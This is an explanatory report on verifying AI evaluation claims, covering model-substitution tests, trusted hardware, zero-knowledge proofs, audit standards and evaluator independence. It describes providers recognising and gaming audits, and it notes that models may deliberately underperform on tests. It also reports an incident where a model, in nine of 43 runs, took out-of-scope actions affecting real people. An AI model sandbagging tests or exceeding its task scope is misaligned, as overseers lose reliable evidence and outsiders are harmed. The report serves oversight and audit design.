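Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim in 18 settings. The claimed models were three open models and five closed ones, which they reached through a commercial gateway. CertClaim's false-alarm rate was consistent with the 5% target in all 18 settings, while KBF's was in 12 and Model Equality Testing's in one. Given a randomly chosen substitute and a randomly chosen genuine service, CertClaim rated the substitute as more suspicious about 99% of the time. It was weakest at detecting models made by blending the claimed model with a close relative.

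CertClaim establishes whether a service runs the right model, but an evaluation result belongs to a particular configuration of that model. The provider might be allowed to turn off Tern 2's reasoning, yet doing so could change how often the model refuses harmful requests. To check whether Plover's 89.6% still applies, the bank would need a list of only the configurations that Plover tested or that someone had shown to behave the same way. Some alarms now counted as false would then be correct, because they would flag configurations that aren't on the shorter list.

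### Routes that change over time

A test may not describe the service a day later, because a host may run a model on many machines with different software or precision, and a request can reach any of them. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that the behaviour of a *route*, meaning a particular model at a particular host, varies over time. It measures both the route's average departure from the official service and its worst departures.

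The test for the average sends 12 fixed prompts 50 times each, requests a single token each time, and compares how often each answer appears with the probabilities that the official API reports. The test for the extremes has the route write 20 sequences of 500 tokens and uses the official API to measure how unlikely each sequence is. Only the official API has to supply probabilities, so the method works on hosts that return only text.

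Wu and colleagues tested seven routes to a DeepSeek model. The official route passed, and all six third-party routes differed significantly from it. DigitalOcean's route had one of the smallest average deviations but the largest extreme deviations, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have considered it one of the better hosts.

That route also did badly on long tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, it passed 82.6% of tasks in the quarter with the least exposure to the model's output and 13.6% in the quarter with the most. Occasional bad stretches could explain this, because a long task is more likely to include one that spoils the result. But long tasks also tend to be harder, and the gap between this route and the comparison route didn't grow steadily with exposure. Wu and colleagues ran the benchmark and the audit at different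 times, and they present bad stretches as an exploratory explanation.

The study measured the average departure in only one period for most routes, so it provides less evidence about change over time than its model of a route would allow. Its practical lesson for the bank is to spread any test over several days and times.

### When only some requests go elsewhere

Suppose the provider sends a random 2% of the bank's requests to a cheaper model. The bank sends 150 test requests. The probability that at least one reaches the cheaper model is

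1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The 95% is the chance that the sample contains at least one answer from the other model, not the chance that the bank catches the provider. On average, three of the 150 answers come from the other model, and the bank doesn't know which ones.

Suppose Tern 2 refuses 89.6% of harmful requests and the cheaper model refuses 70%, so that the mixture refuses 89.2%. In 150 requests, the bank would expect 133.8 refusals from the mixture and 134.4 from Tern 2, but chance alone typically moves the count by about four. Even if the bank knew Tern 2's true refusal rate exactly, it would need roughly 48,000 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. A test that used more information from each answer than whether it was a refusal could work with fewer requests.

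Published results suggest that the share usually has to be much larger than 2%.

| Test | Requests replaced | How often the test noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing, in the trials by Cai and colleagues | 20%, by an 8-bit version of the same model | About 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate |
| KBF, two rounds of questions | 15% to 34%, by a budget model | 95% |
| KBF, two rounds of questions | 22% to 55%, by a model of the same class | 95% |
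| CertClaim, one batch of tasks | About a quarter | 71% to 100% |
| CertClaim, one batch of tasks | Half | 88% to 100% |

The rows involve different models and substitutes, so they don't rank the tests. The KBF figures also come from simulations that replayed stored answers.

### A provider that recognises the test

All these methods assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. A provider that can recognize test requests can send them to the evaluated model and send other customers' requests to a different one. The bank would then find a match even though its own clients were getting answers from the other model.

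Auditors can make their audits harder to recognise by using fresh, ordinary-looking requests. Lu and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on ten leaked audits, and it recognised at least 99.6% of the audits that used invented coding tasks. When they took the tasks from the same real software projects as other users' requests, it recognised at most 1.1%. Wu and colleagues point out that keeping the questions secret only delays recognition, because questions can leak and a provider can learn what kind to expect.

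Cryptographic and hardware proofs don't depend on keeping questions secret, but *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 defences and finds none of this kind that customers could use against a provider without its cooperation. Behavioural tests are therefore better at catching careless providers than deceptive ones. They are still useful, because a provider that loosens a filter and forgets to announce it probably isn't trying to deceive anyone.

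### Permission to test

An outsider may also need permission to run such tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers in their study had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere forbids using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to develop competing products. Together AI, one of the hosts, also prohibits benchmarking.

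The broader clauses probably wouldn't stop a bank from checking a model it pays for, since it isn't building a rival. They pose more of a risk to a university that trains its own models or an evaluator whose clients include a competing developer. Providers sometimes enforce these clauses. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under one, and news reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

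Abraham and Bucknall propose a *safe harbour*, a legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period.

A strict ban on commercial purposes could keep Plover, which charges for its work, and perhaps the bank from benefiting. The timing of the notice also matters, because a provider that knows about a test in advance can prepare to treat those requests well. A rule that let testers notify the provider after collecting the answers but before publishing them would give it a chance to respond without warning it beforehand.

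## Can hardware or cryptography prove that the evaluation was run as reported?

Hardware and cryptography can partly prove that the evaluation was run as reported. A chip with a protected area can sign a statement that a particular program tested a particular model and produced a particular result, and a mathematical proof can show much the same thing without a special chip. Either would give the bank stronger evidence than the developer's word. For example, Plover's record for Tern 2 includes a configuration digest that the developer supplied and Plover could not check. But neither method shows whether the test was good. Researchers have tested most versions of these methods only on models with 13 billion parameters (weights) or fewer, and the leading commercial models probably have far more.

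### How remote attestation works

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor. Software outside it, including the computer's operating system, can't see or change what happens inside. Early TEEs protected a single program with little memory, while newer ones can protect a complete virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

*Remote attestation* lets someone elsewhere find out what software a TEE is running:

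1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes digests of the firmware and software that it loads. Engineers call these digests *measurements*.
3. The software does its work and passes the chip any data that the statement should include, such as the digest of a test result.
4. The chip signs the measurements and the data together.
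5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the ones it expects.

The verifier needs to know which measurements to expect. If the source code is public, anyone can build the software and compute its digest. Otherwise, the verifier has to rely on someone who has inspected the code. The verifier can also send a random number for the chip to sign with the rest of the statement, so that nobody can reply with an old one.

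In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan sums up the result as a "certificate showing that something came from software with a certain hash". The certificate does not show that the software works correctly. If a test program counted every answer as a refusal, the chip would still produce a valid signature.

### An audit that keeps both sides' secrets

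Developers don't want to hand over their weights, and evaluators don't want to reveal their test questions. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose that both sides send their secrets to a trusted execution environment (TEE). Their design has three protocols, for preparing the model, auditing it and serving it to customers.

The preparation protocol is optional, and helps when the full model doesn't fit in the TEE. The TEE creates a new key pair and attests to its software and public key. The developer checks this attestation and encrypts the model so that only this TEE can read it. The TEE decrypts the model, makes a quantised copy, and signs a statement containing the digests of both. Anyone can look up the statement in a transparency log and see that the quantised copy came from the full model.

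The audit protocol starts the same way, with a new TEE and new keys. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and Plover uploads its encrypted questions and test program. The TEE runs the program in a *sandbox*, a walled-off area that keeps the program and the model's code from interfering with the measurements. The TEE then publishes the result with a signed statement about the model, the program and the questions before shutting down.

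According to the paper's text, this statement also covers the result, but in its pseudocode the chip signs only the digests of the model and the audit. An implementation should also sign the result, because otherwise someone could publish a different score next to a valid signature.

The third protocol covers *inference*, or running a model to get an answer. A TEE downloads the earlier statements from the log and includes them in its own attestation. The developer uploads the model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's digest doesn't match. The bank checks the attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. It receives the answer and a signed statement that links the model's digest, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. If Tern 2 gave harmful advice to one of the bank's clients, the bank could later show a court which model produced the advice and how that model had scored.

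This design would have exposed one flaw in the February test of Tern 2: the script sent each request three times and kept the safest answer. The digest of the test program fixes how many times it sends each request, but the program is confidential, so the bank couldn't read it to check. In the design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the program beforehand, and the bank would have to trust that the regulator had read it carefully.

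Plover's human graders can't work inside a TEE. Plover could replace them with grading software, just as Schnabl and colleagues used a classifier to detect toxic answers. Alternatively, the TEE could attest only to the 500 answers, and Plover could sign the grading.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE service. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits per weight. They ran three benchmarks with 500 prompts each: MMLU, a summarising task, and a set of chat messages that includes attempts to provoke toxic answers.

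| | TEE, 4-bit model | Same number of processor cores, no TEE, 4-bit model | Ordinary GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Most language models run on GPUs, which are chips that do many calculations in parallel. Nitro Enclaves run on ordinary processors, which accounts for most of the slowdown. The TEE itself reduced speed by only about a tenth, although it roughly doubled the price because it required a larger rented machine. The paper gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but in its table that is the ratio for the processor without a TEE, and the ratio with the TEE is about 48.

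Even that may be affordable for an audit, though it would be impractical for serving millions of customers. If each of Plover's 500 requests produced a 200-token answer, the test would generate 100,000 tokens. If Tern 2 were a model of this size, generating them would take about 15 hours instead of 8 minutes but still cost less than six dollars.

The gap in MMLU accuracy is more worrying. Quantisation may not explain all of it, since the GPU version also had a different input length limit. Still, the preparation protocol proves only that one model came from the other, and the two may behave differently. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the full model and treat the audit of the quantised one as a valid approximation. If Tern 2's developer did that, the bank would have a signed result for a configuration it doesn't use. Someone would need to show that the approximation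 holds for each kind of test.

Newer hardware makes much of this workaround unnecessary. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU for data centres, has a protected mode and can attest to its own state. Schnabl and colleagues estimated that a version of their system on such GPUs might run for as little as five times the cost of ordinary inference. They noted that this hardware did not yet support several GPUs working together, which very large models need.

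### Model cards made from signed results

An attested result can still be misquoted in a system card. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by having software assemble the card from signed fragments. A small program inside a TEE measures one property of a model or dataset and produces a card fragment, which the chip signs.

They built four kinds of attestation. The first covers the make-up of the training data, such as the proportion of women in it. The second shows that a model was trained on particular data with particular settings. The third ties an accuracy score to a model and a test set, and the fourth ties a single answer to a model and an input. Each attestation contains digests, so a reader can link them by matching those digests. For example, if the accuracy attestation and the answer attestation have the same model digest, the answer came from the model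 that got that accuracy score.

The verifier's software lists the approved measuring programs and the claims each may produce. It rejects any fragment that doesn't match this list and builds the card from the rest. If Plover's result reached the system card this way, the developer couldn't change 89.6% to 98.2%, but it could still leave out an unflattering fragment unless a rule specified which ones had to appear. An outside organisation can also sign a certificate that a test set is suitable for its purpose, which the hardware cannot assess.

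Duddu and colleagues tested the system on Intel's SGX, an early kind of TEE, with models of up to 14.7 million parameters. Attesting to an accuracy score added at most 0.35% to the running time. For a single answer, the overhead ranged from about 40% to 3,955%, because producing the attestation took about 30 milliseconds and the smallest model ran in less than one. Attesting once to a signing key held by the TEE, then signing each answer with that key, reduced the worst-case overhead to 117%.

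### Larger models on protected GPUs

SGX is too limited for language models, so some of the same researchers built a successor, *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026). It combines an H100 GPU with Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. The signed statement includes the GPU's attestation of its firmware and settings, so a verifier would notice if an unprotected GPU had done the work.

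Large datasets create a further difficulty. They often stay on an ordinary disk, which the owner of the machine controls. The owner could let the TEE hash the complete file, then change a question just before the model reads it. To prevent this, the system hashes each record at the moment of use and multiplies the results together:

*H* = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*).

Here *d*₁ is the first record, *h* is a hash function that gives a number, and the multiplication is modulo a very large prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so the program can read the records in random order and still produce one digest for the whole set. Each hash includes the record's position, so swapping two records' positions changes the product.

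Chantasantitam and colleagues ran an unquantised Llama-3.1-8B on all 57 MMLU subjects. With the dataset in protected memory, the run took just under eight minutes, and measurement and attestation took up 2.5% of that time. With the dataset on disk, the run took almost nine minutes, and these steps took up 11.2%. On a translation test, they took up at most 0.5% for all three models tested. These results suggest that Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow because of its hardware, and that the slowness isn't inherent to attestation.

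The percentages for both systems leave out the overhead of the TEE itself, because the comparison runs also took place inside one. Duddu and colleagues cite a benchmark study of the H100 as evidence that language models run about as fast in the GPU's protected mode as outside it. If so, the full overhead of an attested evaluation on one GPU would be small.

Attestation again made producing a single answer much slower. Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, mostly because hashing the 15-gigabyte model took 27 seconds. In a session of 50 prompts, the system hashed the model only once, and the overhead fell to 11.4% of the total time. A provider that kept Tern 2 in protected memory could hash it at startup and reuse that digest all day.

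The system can also attest to changes in a model, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) or quantisation. The developer trained Tern 2 for three more weeks after the February test, and a signed statement could have shown that the released version was made from the tested one by a stated procedure. The bank would then have known where the released version came from, but not how often it refused harmful requests.

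### Proofs that need no special hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a model's calculation was carried out correctly while keeping the weights secret. The developer first publishes a digest of the weights. Software turns the calculation into a long list of equations that hold only if every step is right. The developer then computes a short proof that it knows weights that match the digest and satisfy all the equations. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the calculation.

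Multiplication and addition fit easily into such equations. *NanoZK* (2026) explains that other steps in a language model do not, including the step that turns the model's scores into probabilities. This is one reason the proofs take so much computation.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first complete demonstration of zero-knowledge proofs for evaluation results on many kinds of model. The developer proves that the model produced each answer on the test set and publishes the proofs together. To keep the answers private, the developer can add a proof that reveals only the final score.

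A customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that the same weights could have produced it. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove", because the customer gets the answer immediately and the proof later. The delay weakens the guarantee, because a late proof shows only that the provider has a model that can give this answer, and a different model may have given it at the time. If customers challenge enough answers at random, the provider will find it hard to serve a different model without failing a challenge.

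The proofs were slow even for tiny models. Each token needed its own proof, which took 46 minutes to generate for a language model with 250,000 parameters, about 32,000 times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B. At that rate, proving the 100,000 tokens in Plover's test would take almost nine years on one machine, although many machines could share the work. Checking a proof took less than three seconds.

zkLLM, another system from 2024, made proofs practical for much larger models. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) credits its use of GPUs and of lookup tables for the steps that equations handle badly, and reports that it works for models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.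 For a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 input tokens, *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) gives a proving time of about 15 minutes.

Suppose Tern 2 had 7 billion parameters and one proof could cover a request and its complete answer. Proving Plover's 500 results would then take about 54 hours, which is reasonable for an important evaluation. If each token needed a separate proof, it would take about 15 months.

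Such a proof shows that the committed weights turn a given input into a given output. It doesn't cover the choice of questions or the grading, and it covers the input filter only if the developer proves that part too. If the filter blocked 40 of Plover's 500 requests before they reached the model, a proof about the weights alone wouldn't cover those 40 refusals.

A faster method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the intermediate values of a run in about six milliseconds. The provider then reveals the values along one path through the network for the customer to check. The proof includes some of the weights, so it isn't zero-knowledge. Its security also depends on an assumption about how much internal values differ between models. That assumption is newer and less tested than the ones behind ordinary cryptography.

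Even the stronger proofs require some trust. The method South and colleagues used depends on public parameters generated from random secrets, and anyone who knew all the secrets could forge proofs. Many people contribute to the parameters, and the system stays secure as long as at least one destroys their secret. NanoZK avoids this setup, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break its security.

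### Checking an answer by running the model again

An auditor who has the weights can use a method that takes much less computation. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a compact record of the model's internal values as it writes an answer. The auditor then runs the same model on the same text and compares the values with the record.

Ordinary digests of the model's internal values might not match between the provider and the auditor, because different GPUs round numbers slightly differently. Ong and colleagues noticed that large internal values vary less than small ones, so they keep the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens, and compress them into 258 bytes. The auditor accepts small differences and rejects large ones. In tests on three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, the method detected every change of model,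 prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the provider and auditor used different kinds of GPU.

Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the auditor already has the complete text and can process all its tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on computers its developers had no reason to trust, reports that checking was up to 100 times faster. The project rewarded contributors for valid work and penalised them for invalid work. It could also save effort by checking only a random sample, since contributors wouldn't know which pieces it would check.

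The bank has no copy of Tern 2's weights, so it couldn't use this method itself. A government institute with access to the weights could use it on the bank's behalf, and the records for all 500 answers would take up only about a megabyte. The institute could then confirm that Tern 2 generated the answers in Plover's report, but it couldn't tell whether someone had generated three answers to each request and discarded two, because each remaining answer would have a valid record.

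### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Who or what the relying party must trust | What the evidence ties together | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Amazon's TEE, and whoever reviewed the test program | Model, test program, questions and result; also served answers | About 48 times the GPU price, on an ordinary processor | 8 billion parameters, at 4 bits |
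| Duddu and colleagues | Intel, and whoever approved the measuring program | Model, test set and accuracy; also training data and single answers | At most 0.35% for an accuracy score, plus the TEE | 14.7 million |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Intel, NVIDIA, and the source of the expected digests | Model, test set and score; also fine-tuning and chat sessions | 0.1% to 11% of running time for an evaluation, plus the TEE | 8 billion |
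| South and colleagues | The proof system and its setup | Weights, inputs and outputs, or only the score | 46 minutes per token for a tiny language model | 1.1 million (part of an image model) |
| zkLLM | The proof system | Weights, input and output | About 6 minutes per run at 7 billion parameters | 13 billion |
| Ong and colleagues | An auditor who has the weights | Model, prompt, precision and answer | One fast rerun, and 258 bytes per 32 tokens | About 10 billion |

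A TEE with a protected GPU would be the most practical choice for a developer that wanted to attest to an evaluation this year. It can run ordinary test software at close to normal speed and cover the filter and the scoring program as well as the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense when the relying party distrusts every available chip maker and can wait for the result.

### When someone breaks the hardware

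With a TEE, the bank has to trust the chip's manufacturer and its keys instead of the developer's account of the test. Someone who extracted a chip's signing key could sign a statement that a test ran when it hadn't. Researchers have extracted such keys from some TEEs, and Duddu and colleagues leave that problem to the manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues list several other kinds of demonstrated attacks, including ones that manipulate how a computer addresses its memory.

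Chantasantitam and colleagues used formal verification software to check that their protocol's design meets its security goals, but they assumed that nobody attacks the hardware physically. That assumption is a serious weakness in an evaluation, because the developer may own the machine, have unlimited private access to it, and want a better score. By contrast, companies often use TEEs to protect their data from a cloud provider that has little to gain from breaking into the machine. Running the test in a data centre whose owner has no interest in the result would be safer.

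Another precaution is to repeat the audit on TEEs from different manufacturers, so that each relying party can choose which one to trust. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that every extra TEE also receives the weights and questions, and one broken TEE is enough to leak them.

Because the measurements include the firmware, a verifier can reject statements from firmware versions with known flaws. An attestation can therefore lose its value even if the model stays the same. If researchers broke the relevant TEE in August, the bank would have to ask whether anyone could have used the same attack in April, when Plover ran its test.

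Ansari examined twenty ways to govern AI models in use and found that fifteen, including some verification methods, use technology already in commercial production. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A bank probably doesn't face such an opponent, but a government checking whether another is complying with an AI treaty might.

### Attesting to the model that customers use

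Even a perfect proof of Plover's test would apply only to the model in the TEE on the day of the test. South and colleagues warn of a "Volkswagen scenario", in which a developer trains a safe version of a model, reports its safety results, and then serves a version without the safety training. To rule this out, the provider would also have to attest to the model it serves, and both attestations would have to contain the same digests.

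Some companies already build attested services, mainly to protect privacy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for the user's device, and Apple lets outsiders inspect the software that runs on its servers. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) also names Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing and similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. In such systems, the user's software can check the server's measurements before sending the prompt over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

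A privacy guarantee doesn't necessarily identify the model. The measurements show that approved software is handling the prompt, but this software often loads the model's weights after it starts because they are too large to include in the measured image. The provider could then load different weights without changing the measurements. To link the service to an evaluation, the software would also have to hash the weights and include the digest in its attestation.

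Most services also have many parts. Zhou and colleagues divide these services into five layers: the supply of models, the software that runs them, the interface that receives requests, the assembly of prompts and documents, and the use of the output. A request to Tern 2 might pass through a router and an input filter before it reaches the model, and the model might then call a search tool. If the provider attested only to the machine running the model, the bank wouldn't find out that someone had loosened the filter in June.

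Attesting to each part separately isn't enough either. Shiina and colleagues describe this problem in a system that records every disclosure of a user's data in a log. A provider could run two genuine copies of the log, write a disclosure in one and show the user the other. Both copies would pass remote attestation because both run the right software. The solution is to give the log its own key and have the model's server attest that it uses the log with that key. Tern 2's provider could similarly run the approved filter but send the bank's requests around it. The part that receives the bank's requests would therefore have to check the filter and the model and refuse to use any others.

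Attestations will still not cover some parts of the evaluation. An attestation can record that Tern 2 had access to the search engine, but not what the search engine will return tomorrow, because it belongs to another company and its results may change from hour to hour.

If the provider attested to the router, the filter and the weights, the bank would no longer need to trust a manifest on the provider's website. The bank's software could check the digests each time it connected, and send clients' questions only to servers whose digests matched those in Plover's record.

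## Who signs, and what makes the signature worth relying on?

A signature on an evaluation is worth relying on if the signer knows how to test the model, has seen enough to justify the conclusion, and can publish an unwelcome result without losing the work. The bank's software can confirm that Plover's record has a valid signature and covers the right configuration of Tern 2, but it can't check any of these conditions. Plover might still be careless, or too dependent on the developer to report bad news.

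### What an accountant's opinion promises

In an *assurance engagement*, an accountant examines subject matter against agreed criteria, gathers evidence, and gives an opinion at a stated level of assurance. Many accountants follow an international standard, ISAE 3000, for work outside ordinary financial audits. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* describes the standard's five roles. The responsible party answers for the subject matter, a measurer or evaluator measures it, an engaging party commissions the work, a practitioner gives the opinion, and the intended users rely on it.

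In the Tern 2 case, the developer is both the responsible party and the engaging party, and the bank is an intended user. Plover also has two roles, because it counted the refusals and then signed for its own count. Accountants allow this and call it a *direct engagement*, but it means nobody else has checked Plover's count. When a company publishes its accounts, by contrast, the company calculates the profit and an auditor checks it.

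An accountant can offer two levels of assurance. *Reasonable assurance*, the higher level, is what an audit of annual accounts provides. The accountant gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong opinion acceptably low, then states that the accounts are fairly presented. For *limited assurance*, the accountant does less work, often mainly questioning staff and comparing figures, and reports only that nothing came up to suggest the accounts are wrong.

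Suppose Tern 2's developer claims that its input filter was on for every customer from April to June. For limited assurance, an accountant might interview the engineers and read their summary of changes. For reasonable assurance, the accountant would probably also inspect the original change log, test a sample of requests and find out who could switch the filter off. Unlike the 95% interval in Plover's record, which allows only for chance, an assurance level also has to allow for mistakes and dishonesty.

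AI evaluation already has subject matter and evidence, and a single test can have precise criteria. It lacks agreed criteria for broader claims such as "the risk is low". It also has no standard levels of assurance, so a reader who sees "independently evaluated" learns almost nothing about how thorough the evaluation was. BABL AI, which audits AI systems, argues that the framework exists and the field needs the right content for it. This seems correct, though an audit firm has an interest in saying so. An accountant could follow ISAE 3000 exactly and still not know how many harmful requests to send, or what refusal rate is good enough for a bank.

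### A scale of assurance for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a more specific arrangement called *frontier AI auditing*, which combines evaluation and verification. In evaluation, the auditor measures something, as Plover did when it counted refusals. In verification, the auditor checks whether a particular claim by the developer is true, such as the claim that the filter covers every customer. Plover's test can't verify that claim, because the developer could have exempted its largest customers from the filter without changing anything Plover saw.

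Auditors would get access to non-public information, including model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. Plover's test, which used only the API, therefore wouldn't count as an audit. Brundage and colleagues expect this kind of access to become more important. Developers may use their most dangerous models only internally, and they already withhold some details of risks and safeguards that criminals could use. More capable models may also deliberately do badly on tests. An auditor would look at the whole company as well as its models, since a good score for Tern 2 provides little assurance if its weights are easy to steal.

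The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each level the auditor takes less for granted than at the one below.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the bank could conclude about Tern 2 | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and looks mainly at one system | It behaved as reported, if the developer's information was accurate | Yes, as the best of current practice |
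| AAL-2 | Has more non-public access, relies less on the company's statements and considers company-wide risks | Some of the developer's important claims have also survived direct checks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and examines the full range of relevant systems and processes | Serious errors are unlikely, but an elaborate deception remains possible | No |
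| AAL-4 | Gathers enough evidence to rule out deception that would matter | The developer has not misled the auditor about anything important | No |

At AAL-1, the developer could still give the auditor the digest of the wrong manifest. Trusted hardware could remove the need to trust the developer on this point, but the audit would remain at AAL-1 because the auditor would still depend on the developer for other things.

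A level printed beside a result in a system card would be useful only if someone stopped evaluators from overstating it. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, which would presumably get more work under such a system. That is a reason to want outside views on what the higher levels would cost, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

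### Private evaluators, government institutes and audit firms

Most private evaluators are small specialist organisations. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, is one of the best known. Such groups often understand the models better than anyone else outside the developers. But they need the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant this permission through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then influence when the evaluation happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

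Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but their priorities can change with their government's, and a government may want its own country's developers to succeed. Nine countries and the European Union work together on testing through a network they set up in November 2024. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has since "re-focused" on the science of evaluation. Now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), it has issued best-practice guidance that describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption.

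Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that a government institute will publish bad news about a named model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its report on 4 August. Anthropic published its own investigation in October, alongside an independent one.

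AISI's testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on general-release models such as Fable 5, so the nine runs do not show how often Fable 5 would do the same. AISI had also deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. AISI was therefore reporting on an incident that its own setup had helped make possible, which is another reason a second investigator was useful.

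Audit firms bring experience with evidence, as well as strict rules on conflicts of interest. SE Gyges (2026) writes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. Few audit firms know AI as well as the specialists do, though Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations could fill such gaps by forming consortia or subcontracting. A large firm may also sell other services to the developer, or use the developer's models to serve clients, which gives it more to lose from a harsh report.

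| Signer | Who usually pays | Main advantage | A question for the bank to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private evaluator | Donors, or the developer through fees or free use of its models | Knows how AI tests go wrong | Could it afford to lose this developer's cooperation? |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Does not need the developer's money | Did it test the version that customers use? |
| Audit firm | The company it audits | Has professional rules and experience with evidence | Who on the team understands the model? |

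No single kind of signer is best for every claim. A specialist is probably the right choice for the refusal test, while an audit firm could check whether the developer kept the filter on.

### The terms of an evaluator's access

In September 2026 several AI companies called for *embedded* evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, welcomed the idea and set five conditions:

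1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company embeds several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them disclose where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence, and can speak directly to the company's board.
4. Companies can't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, whether by suing or by cutting off an evaluator's funding.
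5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The third condition allows redactions, but only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The signatories want terms like these to become standard and enforceable. They give the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example and list METR among its early adopters.

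Anthropic had committed to embedding evaluators that month. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people from METR received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

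This largely meets the second and fifth conditions. The third is harder to judge. In work METR published in November, Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information, which is more than the letter allows, even if its actual reasons were among those the letter permits.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, wrote that outside assessments can confirm claims about dangerous capabilities and safeguards, make the methods more independent and add expertise. It recommended them "where appropriate", which leaves a lot of discretion to the company under assessment.

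The letter bans payment that depends on findings, but an evaluator may still have a financial reason to please the developer. Plover received a fixed fee for its February test and would have been paid the same if Tern 2 had refused only half the requests. But it might reasonably have feared that the developer wouldn't hire it again after a poor result. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that companies pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator would then no longer depend on one developer's fee, though it might still depend on the goodwill of developers as a group unless people outside the industry decided who got the money.

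### METR's review of a published risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long section on *misalignment*, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR then reviewed the section. Unlike Plover's test, this review was an outsider's judgement on a developer's published claim, so it resembles an ordinary audit.

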